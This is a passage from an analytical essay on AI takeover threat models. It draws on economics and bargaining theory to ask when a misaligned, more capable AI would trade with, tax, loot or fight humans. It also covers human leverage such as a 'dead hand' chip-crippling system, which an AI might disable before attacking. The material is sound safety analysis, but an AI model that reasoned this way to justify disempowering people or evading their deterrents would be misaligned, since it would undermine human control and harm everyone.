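| 99% | 1 | 98 | 1 | 1 to 2 |

The range of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to war is always as wide as the damage war would do, so a less destructive war narrows it. A stronger AI moves the range towards a smaller human share. Every row has at least one such division, but in the last row humans get almost nothing.

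The two sides also have to agree roughly on who would win. If each thought it had a 70% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 of the 100 at stake, each would expect 56 from fighting, and no division of the 100 could satisfy both. Salib told Filan that wars come from such differences in estimates, and that uncertainty shared by both sides need not cause one. He agreed with Filan that good tests of what AIs can do would help. In the article, Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs partly because secrecy would make the AIs' strength harder to judge.

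Humans who had no hope of winning a war against an AI could still inflict losses on it. Retreating armies have often burned their own crops to keep them from the enemy. Salib and Goldstein suggest a modern version, a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI attacked. The system might hurt the AI badly while doing much less harm to people, whose ordinary computing mostly runs on other hardware. It would not have to work every time. If humans were certain to lose a war but could reliably destroy 20 of the 100 at stake, the AI would do better to let them keep up to 20 than to fight.

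This is the most promising part of the model for a much weaker side, since it does not depend on humans winning or on their work being useful. But an AI might find the system and disable it before attacking. The damage might also be temporary. If war reduced an AI's output by a fifth for five years, an AI patient enough to have a yearly δ of 0.99 would lose about 1% of the value of its whole future, which is about as little as it would lose in the war in the last row.

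### How far away the limit is

Salib and Goldstein concede that cooperation would end if AI became powerful enough, but reply that only an extraordinarily powerful AI would reach that point. To lose almost nothing by going to war, it would need cheap weapons that killed or disabled people too fast for them to destroy anything in response, and that left everything valuable intact. To have no use for trade, it would need so much time, energy and computing power that it never had to choose between tasks. Otherwise it might gain from leaving some work to humans, even work it could do better itself, because of comparative advantage.

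The reply shows that some peaceful deal could remain better than war for a long time, but not that any particular deal would last that long. Salib and Goldstein say the AI's choice depends on whether disempowering humans is worth more to it than continuing to cooperate, and this can change well before the AI could fight without risk or loss. If an AI holds half of all resources, and war would destroy 20% of the total and leave the rest to the winner, then, ignoring trade, fighting becomes the better choice once the AI's chance of winning passes 62.5%. An AI with a 70% chance would still face a 30% risk of losing everything, but humans would already have to give up some of their half to keep the peace.

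Salib and Goldstein also draw on evidence about trade and peace among humans. They cite Saumitra Jha's finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review by Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider found about twice as many studies linking trade between countries to peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence reasonably supports the idea that trade discourages violence, but in most of these cases both sides could still harm each other.

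Salib gave Filan an example with a much wider gap in power. He said the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without meeting any real military obstacle, but it doesn't, because fighting costs something and Guatemalans are happy to sell it coffee. But the United States also has to consider other governments and its own voters, so the example does not isolate the effect of trade. Trade also did not stop the CIA from helping to overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954. That government had taken land from an American fruit company, and trade continued after the coup.

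## What humans could still offer a far more capable AI

Humans who could no longer hurt an AI could still stop trading with it. In the earlier threshold formula, P would then be what the AI could produce without them. The threat to stop would be serious if P was much less than what the AI got from trade, but if the two were equal, no amount of patience would make the AI keep a deal. The force of this last punishment therefore depends on what human work would be worth to an AI that was better at every job.

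### Comparative advantage in numbers

Suppose an AI has 100 hours of computing a day. In each hour it can either design 10 new machines or use robots to make 5 repairs. Each hour of computing also causes enough wear to require one repair, so the AI needs 100 repairs a day. Humans have 100 hours of labour a day.

| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
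| AI | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Humans | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose an AI is 100 times better than humans at designing and five times better at repairs. Working alone, it spends 20 hours on 100 repairs and produces 800 designs in the other 80. If it pays humans one design for each repair, it can spend all 100 hours designing and keep 900 of its 1,000 designs. Humans get 100 designs, although they could have produced only 10 if they had designed instead. Humans have a comparative advantage in repairs because they give up fewer designs per repair than the AI does. Any price between 0.1 and 2 designs per repair leaves both sides better off.

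This doesn't guarantee that humans can earn enough to live on. If the AI became ten times better at repairs and no better at designing, each repair it did itself would mean giving up only 0.2 designs, so it would pay humans no more than that for a repair. If a worker needed 0.5 designs for every hour worked to cover food and housing, humans would starve despite their comparative advantage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes a similar objection about ordinary labour markets, where humans could keep an advantage in a few remaining tasks while wages collapsed.

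Comparative advantage doesn't protect humans from replacement either. The theory compares trading with leaving each other alone, but a strong AI might be able to take the land and energy that keep humans alive and use them to run more computers. In the example, an AI that does its own repairs gets 8 designs from each extra hour of computing. If the humans' resources could run more than 12.5 extra hours of computing a day, the AI would have more than the 900 designs it keeps by trading, not counting what it would lose in taking them. A commenter on the forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* concludes that humans would have a comparative advantage "only in theory", since it would make more sense to use what sustains them to produce more AI labour.

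The price also determines how much the AI would lose if humans stopped working. Suppose the AI can refuse to pay for a day's repairs and keep all 1,000 designs, but humans then never work for it again.

| Designs paid per repair | Humans get | AI keeps | AI's daily loss if humans stop | Lowest δ at which the AI pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 990 | 190 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 100 | 0.50 |
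| 1.9 | 190 | 810 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 0 | 1 |

The more humans earn, the less the AI loses by driving them away. At a price of 2, humans get everything their work is worth, so the AI does just as well without them. At a price of 1, a permanent strike would make the AI lose 11% of what it gets and humans lose 90% of what they get, so the AI might reasonably doubt that humans would keep striking.

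### Noah Smith's case for human jobs

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. In one of his examples, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. But using the AI to see the patient means giving up $2,000 of engineering work to make $1,000, so the human doctor gets the job. This works because computing power is limited and human work doesn't use it up.

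Many readers objected that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replies that cheaper AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses, so using AI for anything else means giving up more. In the example above, this is right if the AI becomes ten times better at designing and no better at repairs. It would then give up 20 designs for each repair it did itself, and humans could earn up to 20 designs per repair. If it becomes ten times better at both, it still gives up only 2 designs per repair. At a price of 1 design per repair, it would still lose 100 designs a day if humans stopped work, but this would be 1% of what it gets with trade instead of 11%. Human work can therefore keep its value while the threat to withdraw it becomes much weaker.

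Smith makes an important exception for energy, which humans and AI both need. If more energy were all it took to get more computing, starving people to run more AI could be profitable. He points out that farms use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and that growing crops for sale probably worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. But he doubts that energy will be the only limit on computing. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. In a 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he describes the essay as a case for some legal limit on the energy and land data centres can use.

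Salib and Goldstein rely on the same distinction. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay people in energy or vaccine formulas to look after its servers, so that it can use its chips to find primes. If it is short of energy, it will do the work itself, because it uses less energy than a human would. It then has an incentive to seize the world's power stations and "let humans starve in the dark."

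Human work would thus have to compete on cost with making more chips. A chip shortage could last for years, since factories are slow to build, but an AI that could build its own would turn energy and materials into computing whenever this was cheaper than hiring people. Smith's safeguards also depend on humans being in charge. He assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists AI demanding to own itself as a separate worry. A government that could still ration an AI's electricity would have much more leverage over it than one that could only threaten to stop trading.

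### Wages under full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work and total computing power kept growing. The economy can't keep growing without more of some kinds of work, called "bottleneck" work, which probably include producing energy. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, is "supplementary". In the long run, AI does every kind of bottleneck work, although humans may keep doing some of it too.

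This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, which suggests that each side should specialise, but the supply of human labour is fixed while computing grows. If the AI in the example had 1,000 hours of computing a day, it would need 1,000 repairs. Humans could make only 100 of them, so the AI would have to make the other 900 itself. An hour of human work would then be worth the fifth of an hour of computing it saved, or 2 designs.

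In Restrepo's model, when all work is a bottleneck, total output approaches

A × (Q + H),

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the amount of computing it would take to replace all human workers, and A is what a unit of computing produces. Before full automation, people and machines each made the other more productive. Here human work simply adds to what the machines produce. A worker's wage is A times the computing needed to replace that worker. Wages for supplementary work that AI leaves to humans are lower still, since employers would otherwise automate it. As Q grows, the share of income that goes to workers, H / (Q + H), falls towards zero.

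A falling share doesn't have to mean low pay. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. In a version of the model where AI also does scientific research, better technology keeps raising what each unit of computing produces, which by the same formula would also raise wages. But Restrepo notes that the zone argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He expects this problem to be limited, since AI should help expand the supply of land and energy. The zone would also need protection from anyone strong enough to take its land, and the model doesn't include such a party.

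The result is worse for humans' threat to stop trading than for their living standards. When a worker's wage equals the cost of the computing that replaces them, the AI loses nothing if humans leave, as in the last row of the price table. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that after full automation "we would not be missed."

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change as machines take over human work. They assume that machines take over tasks in order of how much computing each requires, starting with the least demanding. At first automation raises wages, because plentiful machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, too many workers compete for too few tasks, and wages fall until a worker earns only what an equally productive machine would, which can happen before automation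 is complete. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about four fifths of all tasks and then fall by about 85%. If full automation takes 20 years, wages in their simulation grow slightly and then collapse before the end. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three.

Wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks that machines can't do. But Korinek and Suh find that this no longer holds if production also needs resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When 10% of income goes to such resources, wages in their simulation peak after about ten years, and workers lose their scarcity value after 25 years.

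People might also reserve some jobs for humans even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. But the customers would mostly be other people, so an AI would lose little if people stopped performing religious services for one another. Salib and Goldstein speculate that AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer human work for certain tasks. An AI with that preference would lose something if humans refused to work, but nobody knows how to ensure that an AI has it.

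### Ants, horses and mitochondria

Humans don't trade with ants, and people often cite this as a reason to doubt that AI would trade with humans. Katja Grace (2023) thinks the obstacle to trading with ants is communication. Ants could do plenty of jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, digging tunnels and chasing other insects off crops. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, which is probably less than a human cleaner would cost. People can't force ants to do this work; they can only kill them and take their crumbs. They also can't tell ants what they want or what they would pay for it, and an ant might not remember a deal for five minutes. AIs and humans can talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't apply.

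Grace is right that a huge gap in power doesn't by itself rule out trade, but being able to communicate doesn't guarantee trade either. Dogs and horses understand many commands, yet people own them, breed them and decide what they get in return. Slaves could talk to their owners, who still took their work by force. Humans, unlike ants, can be threatened into doing complicated work, so an AI that wanted human labour might not have to trade for it.

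A second difference is that people can't build a machine that does what an ant does and is as small and cheap as an ant, whereas a far more capable AI could probably build a machine for any job a human can do. Grace largely accepts this and expects that humans will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to humans. She adds that AI may become very powerful well before then, and that people might keep various niche uses in the meantime. Creatures that can do no useful work can still offer to stay out of the way. Grace suggests that people would gladly leave a plate of honey in the garden if this persuaded ants to leave the house. But nobody would give the ants more than it would cost to poison them, so humans who had nothing else to offer would depend on being hard to remove.

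Horses did useful work for people for thousands of years, then lost most of it within a few decades. Mohseni notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but Smith explains that this didn't save them because they competed with other uses of city land and people's time. Their food had become cheaper, so it wasn't the problem. People are in a much stronger position now than horses were because they can own property, vote and strike. But these advantages come from the law, so they would protect people from an AI only if it had a reason to respect the law.

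Mohseni's other case is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that has no mitochondria. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago, and nearly all complex cells still have them or something derived from them. *Monocercomonoides* is a rare exception. Despite the partnership's great age, it lost its mitochondria completely after it acquired another way to do the essential work they still did for it. Mohseni argues that very unequal partnerships last either because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or because it controls the weaker one's reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. In neither of Mohseni's cases did a partner plan ahead or make agreements, so they are better evidence about what happens without such agreements than about what an AI would do.

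### Who would be able to refuse

The discussion so far assumes that humans act as one seller, but the AI would be dealing with billions of people who compete with one another. Mohseni proves that if the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without an agreement, however much the AI depends on what they sell.

To see why, suppose in the repair example that two groups of workers could each make all 100 repairs, and that workers in both groups could earn the equivalent of 0.1 designs an hour elsewhere. If one group asks for 1 design per repair, the other can offer 0.9 and get all the work. They keep undercutting each other until the price falls to 0.1. The AI would lose 190 designs a day if both groups refused to work, but nothing if only one did. Restrepo's workers get a better price because there are too few of them to do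 all the work. Computers have to do the rest, so employers compete for every worker who can reduce the computing they need.

Refusal can therefore punish the AI only if the people refusing control something that has no substitute. Mohseni calls this a chokepoint. A union of all repair workers would be one as long as nobody broke the strike, and so would a company that made an essential part. In a computed example, Mohseni compares a small elite that controls what the AI depends on with the rest of the population, which also has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. The elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost fully independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. To stay better off, the rest need the AI to care about them a great deal, and they need this much earlier. What happens to them may depend on whether the elite shares its gains.

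### How much AI depends on people now

Today's AI depends on people for research and for almost all physical work. Research may be easier to replace. Korinek and Suh treat research as a set of computing tasks like those in any other job, so software could take it over even while people still built and ran all the factories.

AI may take longer to match humans at physical work. In 2026, Salib and Goldstein observed that humans own all the computers and are still far better than machines at most tasks that involve handling complicated objects, such as folding laundry. They don't expect this lead to last very long, but they think some human advantages could last longer than most people predict, because training data for certain tasks may be hard to get and robots may prove clumsier than human hands.

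The world's computing capacity is also still small compared with that of the human workforce. Restrepo cites an estimate from early 2023 that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and puts a human brain's capacity at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. At those rates, matching the brains of 8 billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times that much computing. Companies have added a great deal of computing since, and an AI may need far less than a brain to do the same job, so these figures are a poor guide to when AI could match the whole workforce. But they suggest that human labour as a whole could remain worth hiring for some time after AI can do any single job better.

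Chip production is probably the hardest part of this dependence to replace. It needs factories, power, pure materials and specialised machines, all of which depend on human work. It also has chokepoints, such as the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Korinek and Suh expect chips and the equipment for making them to be bottlenecks in the short term, but note that both can be reproduced, unlike land or minerals. Mohseni argues that AI's dependence on humans would end once it could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. Until then, a few companies and the governments that regulate them could stop the supply of new chips, but most other people have no comparable way to withhold cooperation.

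## Models of an AI that humans cannot sanction

An AI that humans could not punish might still hold back from taking everything they own. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the most direct case for this. He imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips, gives no weight to human welfare, and needs zinc that humans own. He starts with humans who can punish theft, then removes their protections one at a time. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot get away from it, and it cares little about the future.

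### When a sanction deters

In the first case, the AI buys zinc or steals it, and humans then decide whether to punish a theft. If they do, they take back the zinc and impose a sanction, which might be a fine, a limit on the AI's electricity or the loss of a deposit it had posted for good behaviour. The AI prefers stealing unpunished to buying, but it prefers buying to being punished. It will therefore steal unless it expects humans to punish it, and they will do so only if that leaves them better off than accepting the theft.

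Suppose that humans lose 3 whenever they impose a sanction. They will punish a theft of 5 but tolerate a theft of 2. Thompson compares this to the way every society tolerates some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. But an AI could keep stealing 2 at a time, and humans who judged each theft separately would let ten pass and lose 20. Repeated interaction helps because losing 3 on a sanction is worthwhile if it prevents several later thefts. However, sanctions do more harm to humans as they come to depend on the AI. If hospitals and banks ran on it, switching it off for a day could do more harm than most thefts.

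### Leaving for a rival AI

Thompson next supposes that several equally strong AIs each control a different area and that no government can punish them. Each AI can take what it likes from people in its own area but nothing from people elsewhere. People can respond by moving some of their zinc production to a rival's area, so an AI that takes everything now will have less to take later. It may therefore prefer to "skim", taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

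Let S be what the AI gets in the round when it loots, T what it gets per round by skimming, and s what it gets per round once people have left. If people who are looted never come back, skimming is at least as good for the AI when

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

This is the earlier threshold formula with a limited theft in place of an honest deal. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5.

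Leaving helps only if life is better under the rival. Thompson assumes that it is, perhaps because the rival wants less zinc or is kinder. People who leave also lose their mines, farms and houses. Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, points out that a boycott can work against a strong party that stays in one place if the weaker party can move, but fails if only the strong party can move. A boycott could therefore work against an AI tied to its data centres. It would be less likely to work against an AI that could spread to new computers faster than people could emigrate, unless its rivals kept it out.

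### Taxing instead of looting

If the AIs collude, or if one dominates the rest, people cannot switch to another AI. In Thompson's third case, humans have no choices, and the AI can buy their zinc, tax it or seize everything. Seizing everything still lowers the AI's later income, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. The same condition therefore applies, with T as the tax the AI collects each round.

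The best part of Thompson's argument is that output falls without anyone deciding to punish the AI. Each person stops making things that the AI would just take. This requires no organisation or courage, so it is more dependable than a strike or a sanction.

The idea comes from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson asked why people in 1920s China seemed to prefer the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang, who taxed them continually, to the roving bandits he fought. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. A "stationary bandit", who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, can collect every year. He does better by taking only part of what people produce, so that they keep producing, and by protecting them. Olson says such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his territory, and compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

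This ruler raises taxes until any further rise would bring in less. Suppose people produce 100 without taxes, 50 at a tax rate of 50%, and nothing at 100%, with output falling steadily in between. The ruler does best at 50%, where he collects 25 and people keep 25. He also stops spending on public goods while his subjects would still gain from more. In Olson's example, a ruler who gets a third of any extra output stops when his last dollar raises output by three dollars.

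McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that a ruling majority takes less than an autocrat if its members also earn money in the market, because high taxes shrink the economy they earn it from. If their share of market income is large enough, they take nothing for themselves. An AI whose own businesses relied on human suppliers or customers might be a milder ruler for the same reason, but only while it relied on them.

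The AI's restraint also depends on what it could do with the land, mines and power stations it looted from people. If machines replace some of the lost human output, s rises.

| What the AI gets per round after looting (s) | Lowest δ at which it taxes | Value of taxing at δ = 0.9 | Value of looting at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 60 | 28 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 60 | 55 |
| 6 | none below 1 | 60 | 64 |

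Once s reaches 6, the AI loots no matter how patient it is. In the earlier example of shared output, humans could keep a stronger AI peaceful by accepting a smaller share. They may be unable to do that here, because an AI that taxes like Olson's ruler already collects as much as taxes can raise.

Thompson relies on comparative advantage to keep human output valuable to the AI, but this argument fails if the AI could make better use of people's resources itself. Olson similarly argues that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own food to be worth guarding. An AI with good enough robots might have as little reason to keep human taxpayers.

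### What the taxed would have

The AI never trades in either of these two cases. It always gains more by skimming or taxing than by buying, so its only choice is how much to take. Thompson writes that a dominant AI would have a "genuine property right to human output". Humans would have no such right and would keep only what it suited the AI to leave them, which could be far less than they had before AI existed.

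Thompson accepts that enslavement "fits naturally" into his analysis. A slave owner also benefits from what his slaves will produce next year, so a long-term interest in people's output is compatible with treating them terribly. The tax is limited because people can choose to work less. An AI that could watch everyone and force them to work wouldn't have to leave them much more than they needed to stay alive and productive.

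People would invest more if they trusted the AI not to take what they produced. Thompson suggests that the AI might therefore bind itself to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or a fair procedure before taking anything. Olson saw the same incentive in human autocrats but pointed out that nobody can enforce their promises, because a ruler whom a judge could overrule would not be an autocrat.

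*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, raises a different objection. Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and the post gives Stalin and Mao as rulers who don't fit. The objection applies less to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. But nobody can be sure what a misaligned AI would want, and losing revenue might not restrain one whose main aim was to change how people lived.

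### How long the ruler expects to stay

Thompson thinks a superintelligent AI would probably be patient enough to tax, since it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. But its discount factor would be lower if it might lose control of its territory, perhaps to a rival or a newer model. Olson explains that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and that a ruler with no future at all behaves like a roving bandit.

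Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021), in *On the Ends of the State*, tested this by studying the FDLR, an armed group in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Former Rwandan soldiers and militiamen had formed it after taking part in the 1994 genocide. By 2009 it controlled most villages in one chiefdom, where it ran courts and collected taxes. Its poll tax raised about $500 a year from each village, six times what it got there by pillaging. The group was foreign and had weak ties to the population, so kindness is unlikely to explain its restraint.

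In 2009 the Congolese army and UN troops drove the group into a nearby forest. It could no longer tax the villages, but it could still raid them. Pillaging by the group rose by 350% in the villages it had taxed and didn't change in the other villages in the study. A former member of an armed group told the researchers that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it." The rise started from a low level, and the group had controlled only 18 of the 239 villages, but Henn and colleagues checked other explanations, such as retaliation, and ruled them out. The result supports Thompson's claim that a ruler's time horizon matters. It also suggests that humans could make things worse by making an AI less sure of its future gains from cooperation while leaving it able to take what it wants by force.

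Thompson raises a similar worry about proposals to build AIs that care only about the near future, which are meant to give AIs less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. He warns that a powerful AI of this kind would have more reason to loot. Short-sightedness might still be worthwhile if it kept an AI from gaining that power.

Living under a stationary bandit does not always make people better off. In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) collected records from 650 places in eastern Congo. Households gained on balance when a local militia or part of the Congolese army was in charge, but not when the armed group came from outside. An AI that gave no weight to human welfare would be more like the outside groups.

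Rulers there also changed how they governed when a better source of income appeared. In 2000 the price of coltan, a bulky ore used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Armed groups settled at the mines to tax the ore and protect the mining, but they dismantled the tax offices and courts they had been running in the villages where miners spent their money. An AI whose machines became more profitable than its human subjects might neglect those subjects in the same way.

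### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs want the same goods and none can count on coming back. It takes everything if humans build up a surplus, but if they make only enough to live on, there is too little to be worth stealing. The AI can then get a useful amount of zinc only by paying for it before anyone produces it.

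Let E be what the AI gains from the trade and I what it gains by ignoring humans and doing something else. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI pays in advance only if

β ≥ I / E,

where β is the weight it gives to the delivery date. If E is 5 and I is 3, β must be at least 0.6. A less patient AI leaves humans alone, and they live at subsistence.

Thompson takes this model from Leeson's study of west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. Caravans, often of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland from the Angolan coast to get ivory, beeswax and rubber. They controlled the supply of guns to the villages, so they were usually stronger, and they could rob a village and leave. The villagers kept their stocks low and took payment in advance, delivering the goods months or even years later. This credit gave the traders a reason to keep their debtors alive and protect them from other caravans.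 Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. The reports show that such credit was common, but not how often caravans robbed villages anyway.

The traders needed villagers to hunt the elephants and gather the rubber, whereas an AI might be able to mine its own zinc. The traders also paid in goods such as alcohol, cloth and tobacco, which villagers soon used up, so nobody could take the payment later. An AI that paid in machines could take them back. People whose only protection was to use up their payment quickly could not safely own anything lasting that the AI wanted, including the land, power stations and chips they already had.

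Credit was especially poor protection against traders who wanted slaves, because they could seize people immediately, whereas rubber had to be harvested first. Leeson finds few mentions of these credit agreements in the first half of the nineteenth century. They became common after Angola banned the slave trade in 1836 and slavery in 1858, as traders turned from slaves to ivory, rubber and wax. An AI that wanted human labour could likewise seize workers instead of paying them in advance.

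The terms of trade also depended on competition. One traveller complained that villagers with good access to the coast asked more than he could afford. But Leeson notes that a caravan with a monopoly could have paid villagers barely more than they needed to prefer trade to subsistence. In Thompson's model, humans who sell on credit receive their highest possible payoff, but a single dominant AI would not need to offer them that much.

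The AI also has to trust humans to do the work once it has paid them. Both models leave out the effort humans save by breaking their promise. Humans who break it get the same gain from trade as those who keep it, minus whatever the stronger side then seizes. Suppose the advance is worth 5, the work takes effort worth 2, and the AI could seize goods worth 1. Humans would get 3 by keeping their promise and 4 by breaking it, so the AI wouldn't pay in advance. A harsher punishment could solve this problem. Leeson quotes a traveller who reported that a trader took ten men and ten goats when a chief could not repay him.

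Humans get paid in this case, where the AI would take any surplus, but not in the previous one, where it sets a moderate tax, although Thompson considers this case worse for them. Their refusal to produce is more believable here because each person loses nothing by refusing to make a surplus. Under a moderate tax, each person does better by producing and paying the tax, so only an organised strike could make the AI pay them. An AI patient enough to tax people therefore has less need to buy from them.

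### An AI that wants nothing humans make

In all three cases without sanctions, the AI holds back because it wants something that humans will make in the future. If machines can make the same things more efficiently from the same resources, the AI loses nothing when people flee or stop working. Then even a very patient AI might take everything from people who were free to leave. This condition is missing from Thompson's list of what must go wrong.

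Barnett, whose argument Mohseni cites, replies that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. That is plausible if the AI has no use for anything humans own. But the AI might still have a use for their land and energy, or harm them as a side effect of its work, for example by polluting their air and water.

Thompson suggests that humans bribe the AI to stop causing harmful side effects. He relies on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can pay a polluter to stop if the pollution costs them more than stopping would cost the polluter, provided the deal is cheap enough to arrange and enforce. Thompson adds that the worse the harm, the more reason humans have to find a way to pay.

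But humans may be unable to pay an AI to avoid harming them, however much they want to. Suppose an AI's factories threaten to make a region unliveable, and moving them would cost the AI 10. Humans might be willing to give up everything they own to save the region. If their possessions are worth only 1 to the AI, it would lose by accepting the trade. If they are worth 20, the AI could seize them without moving the factories.

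People could instead pay in instalments, handing over newly made goods after each year of clean air. This might work, but only if the AI wanted those goods, and the bribe was meant for an AI that did not want them. Payments would also give the AI a reason to threaten pollution it would otherwise never have caused.

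## Bargaining models and how much leverage or care humans need

Humans who pay an AI to stop polluting are better off than if they had refused, but worse off than if nobody had built the AI. Any deal with a much stronger party can turn out this way. Mohseni uses a bargaining model to work out when a deal leaves humans better off than they were before AI, and how much an AI would have to care about them once they had no leverage.

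### What a bargain protects

In bargaining theory, each side refuses any agreement that gives it less than its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the two sides will choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over their disagreement points. Later versions give more weight to the side with more bargaining power. Both sides therefore do better than they would without a deal. But a side's disagreement point can be far below what it had before the two sides met, so it may accept a deal that leaves it worse off than it was then.

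Mohseni's model divides one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials, between humans and an AI. A share x is worth 1 − e^(−sx) to humans, where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, the share humans need to match that baseline, x_h, falls to 0.25.

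If bargaining fails, humans lose part of their baseline, whether through war or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. Suppose they would lose half, leaving them with 0.32, and the AI could produce half of its full output alone. With equal bargaining power, humans get 26% of the resources, which is worth 0.65 to them. If the AI has four times as much bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or can act faster, they get 17%, worth 0.49. Both sides accept this deal because humans would otherwise have 0.32 and the AI gets 83% of its full output instead of 50%. They reach it without conflict or waste, but the human payoff is 23% lower than before AI existed.

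### How much leverage keeps humans above the baseline

An AI that gives no weight to human welfare will pay humans only for what they can provide or destroy. Independence, θ, is the share of its full output that it could produce with no human contribution. The cost γ is the output that humans could make it lose if bargaining failed, again as a share of its full output. A deal that gives humans x leaves the AI with 1 − x, while no deal leaves it with θ − γ. It prefers the deal only if

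x < 1 − θ + γ.

Humans need more than x_h to be better off than before AI. Without care, this is possible only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The table applies this to the case where x_h is 0.25 and the human baseline is 0.63.

| Independence (θ) | Cost humans can impose (γ) | Limit on the human share | What that share is worth to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
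| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.70 |

If the AI is fully independent, humans can stay above their baseline only if they could destroy more than a quarter of its output. A "dead hand" system that destroyed 20% could still keep the peace, but the AI would leave humans less than 20% of the resources, making them worse off than before.

While the AI still depends on people, it reaches its full output only if humans get a large enough share to keep their workers, institutions and infrastructure going. Mohseni calls this share x̄. If x̄ and x_h are both below 1 − θ + γ, some deal will leave humans above their baseline. If x̄ is higher, there may be no such deal. Suppose θ is 0.6 and γ is 0, so the limit is 0.4, but keeping human society running takes 0.45. Giving humans 0.45 would leave the AI with 0.55, less than the 0.6 it could produce alone. Giving them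 0.3 would match their baseline, but their institutions would fail and the AI would be left with 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42, which is also less than it could produce alone.

The two kinds of leverage respond differently as the AI becomes more capable. If its productivity doubles, both what it gains by working with humans and what it can make alone double. Capability therefore weakens the leverage that comes from working together only if it also makes the AI more independent. The cost γ, however, is a fraction of the AI's output, so it shrinks as output grows if the amount humans can destroy stays the same. If humans can destroy 3 units, γ is 30% when the AI's full output is 10 and 3% when it is 100. Mohseni adds that an AI that pays humans only because of γ would do better if they didn't exist. It would always have a reason to look for a way to disarm them.

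Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum and γ is 0, humans get the higher of their disagreement payoff and what x̄ is worth to them. This holds even for an AI that can produce nothing without them. Mohseni also traces a path along which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together with the amount humans would lose if bargaining failed. On this path, humans fall below their baseline when the AI can make about 34% of its full output alone, although a deal that keeps them above it remains possible until 67%. Competition among AIs for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ. People who controlled a chokepoint could hold out longer than everyone else.

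### How much care could replace leverage

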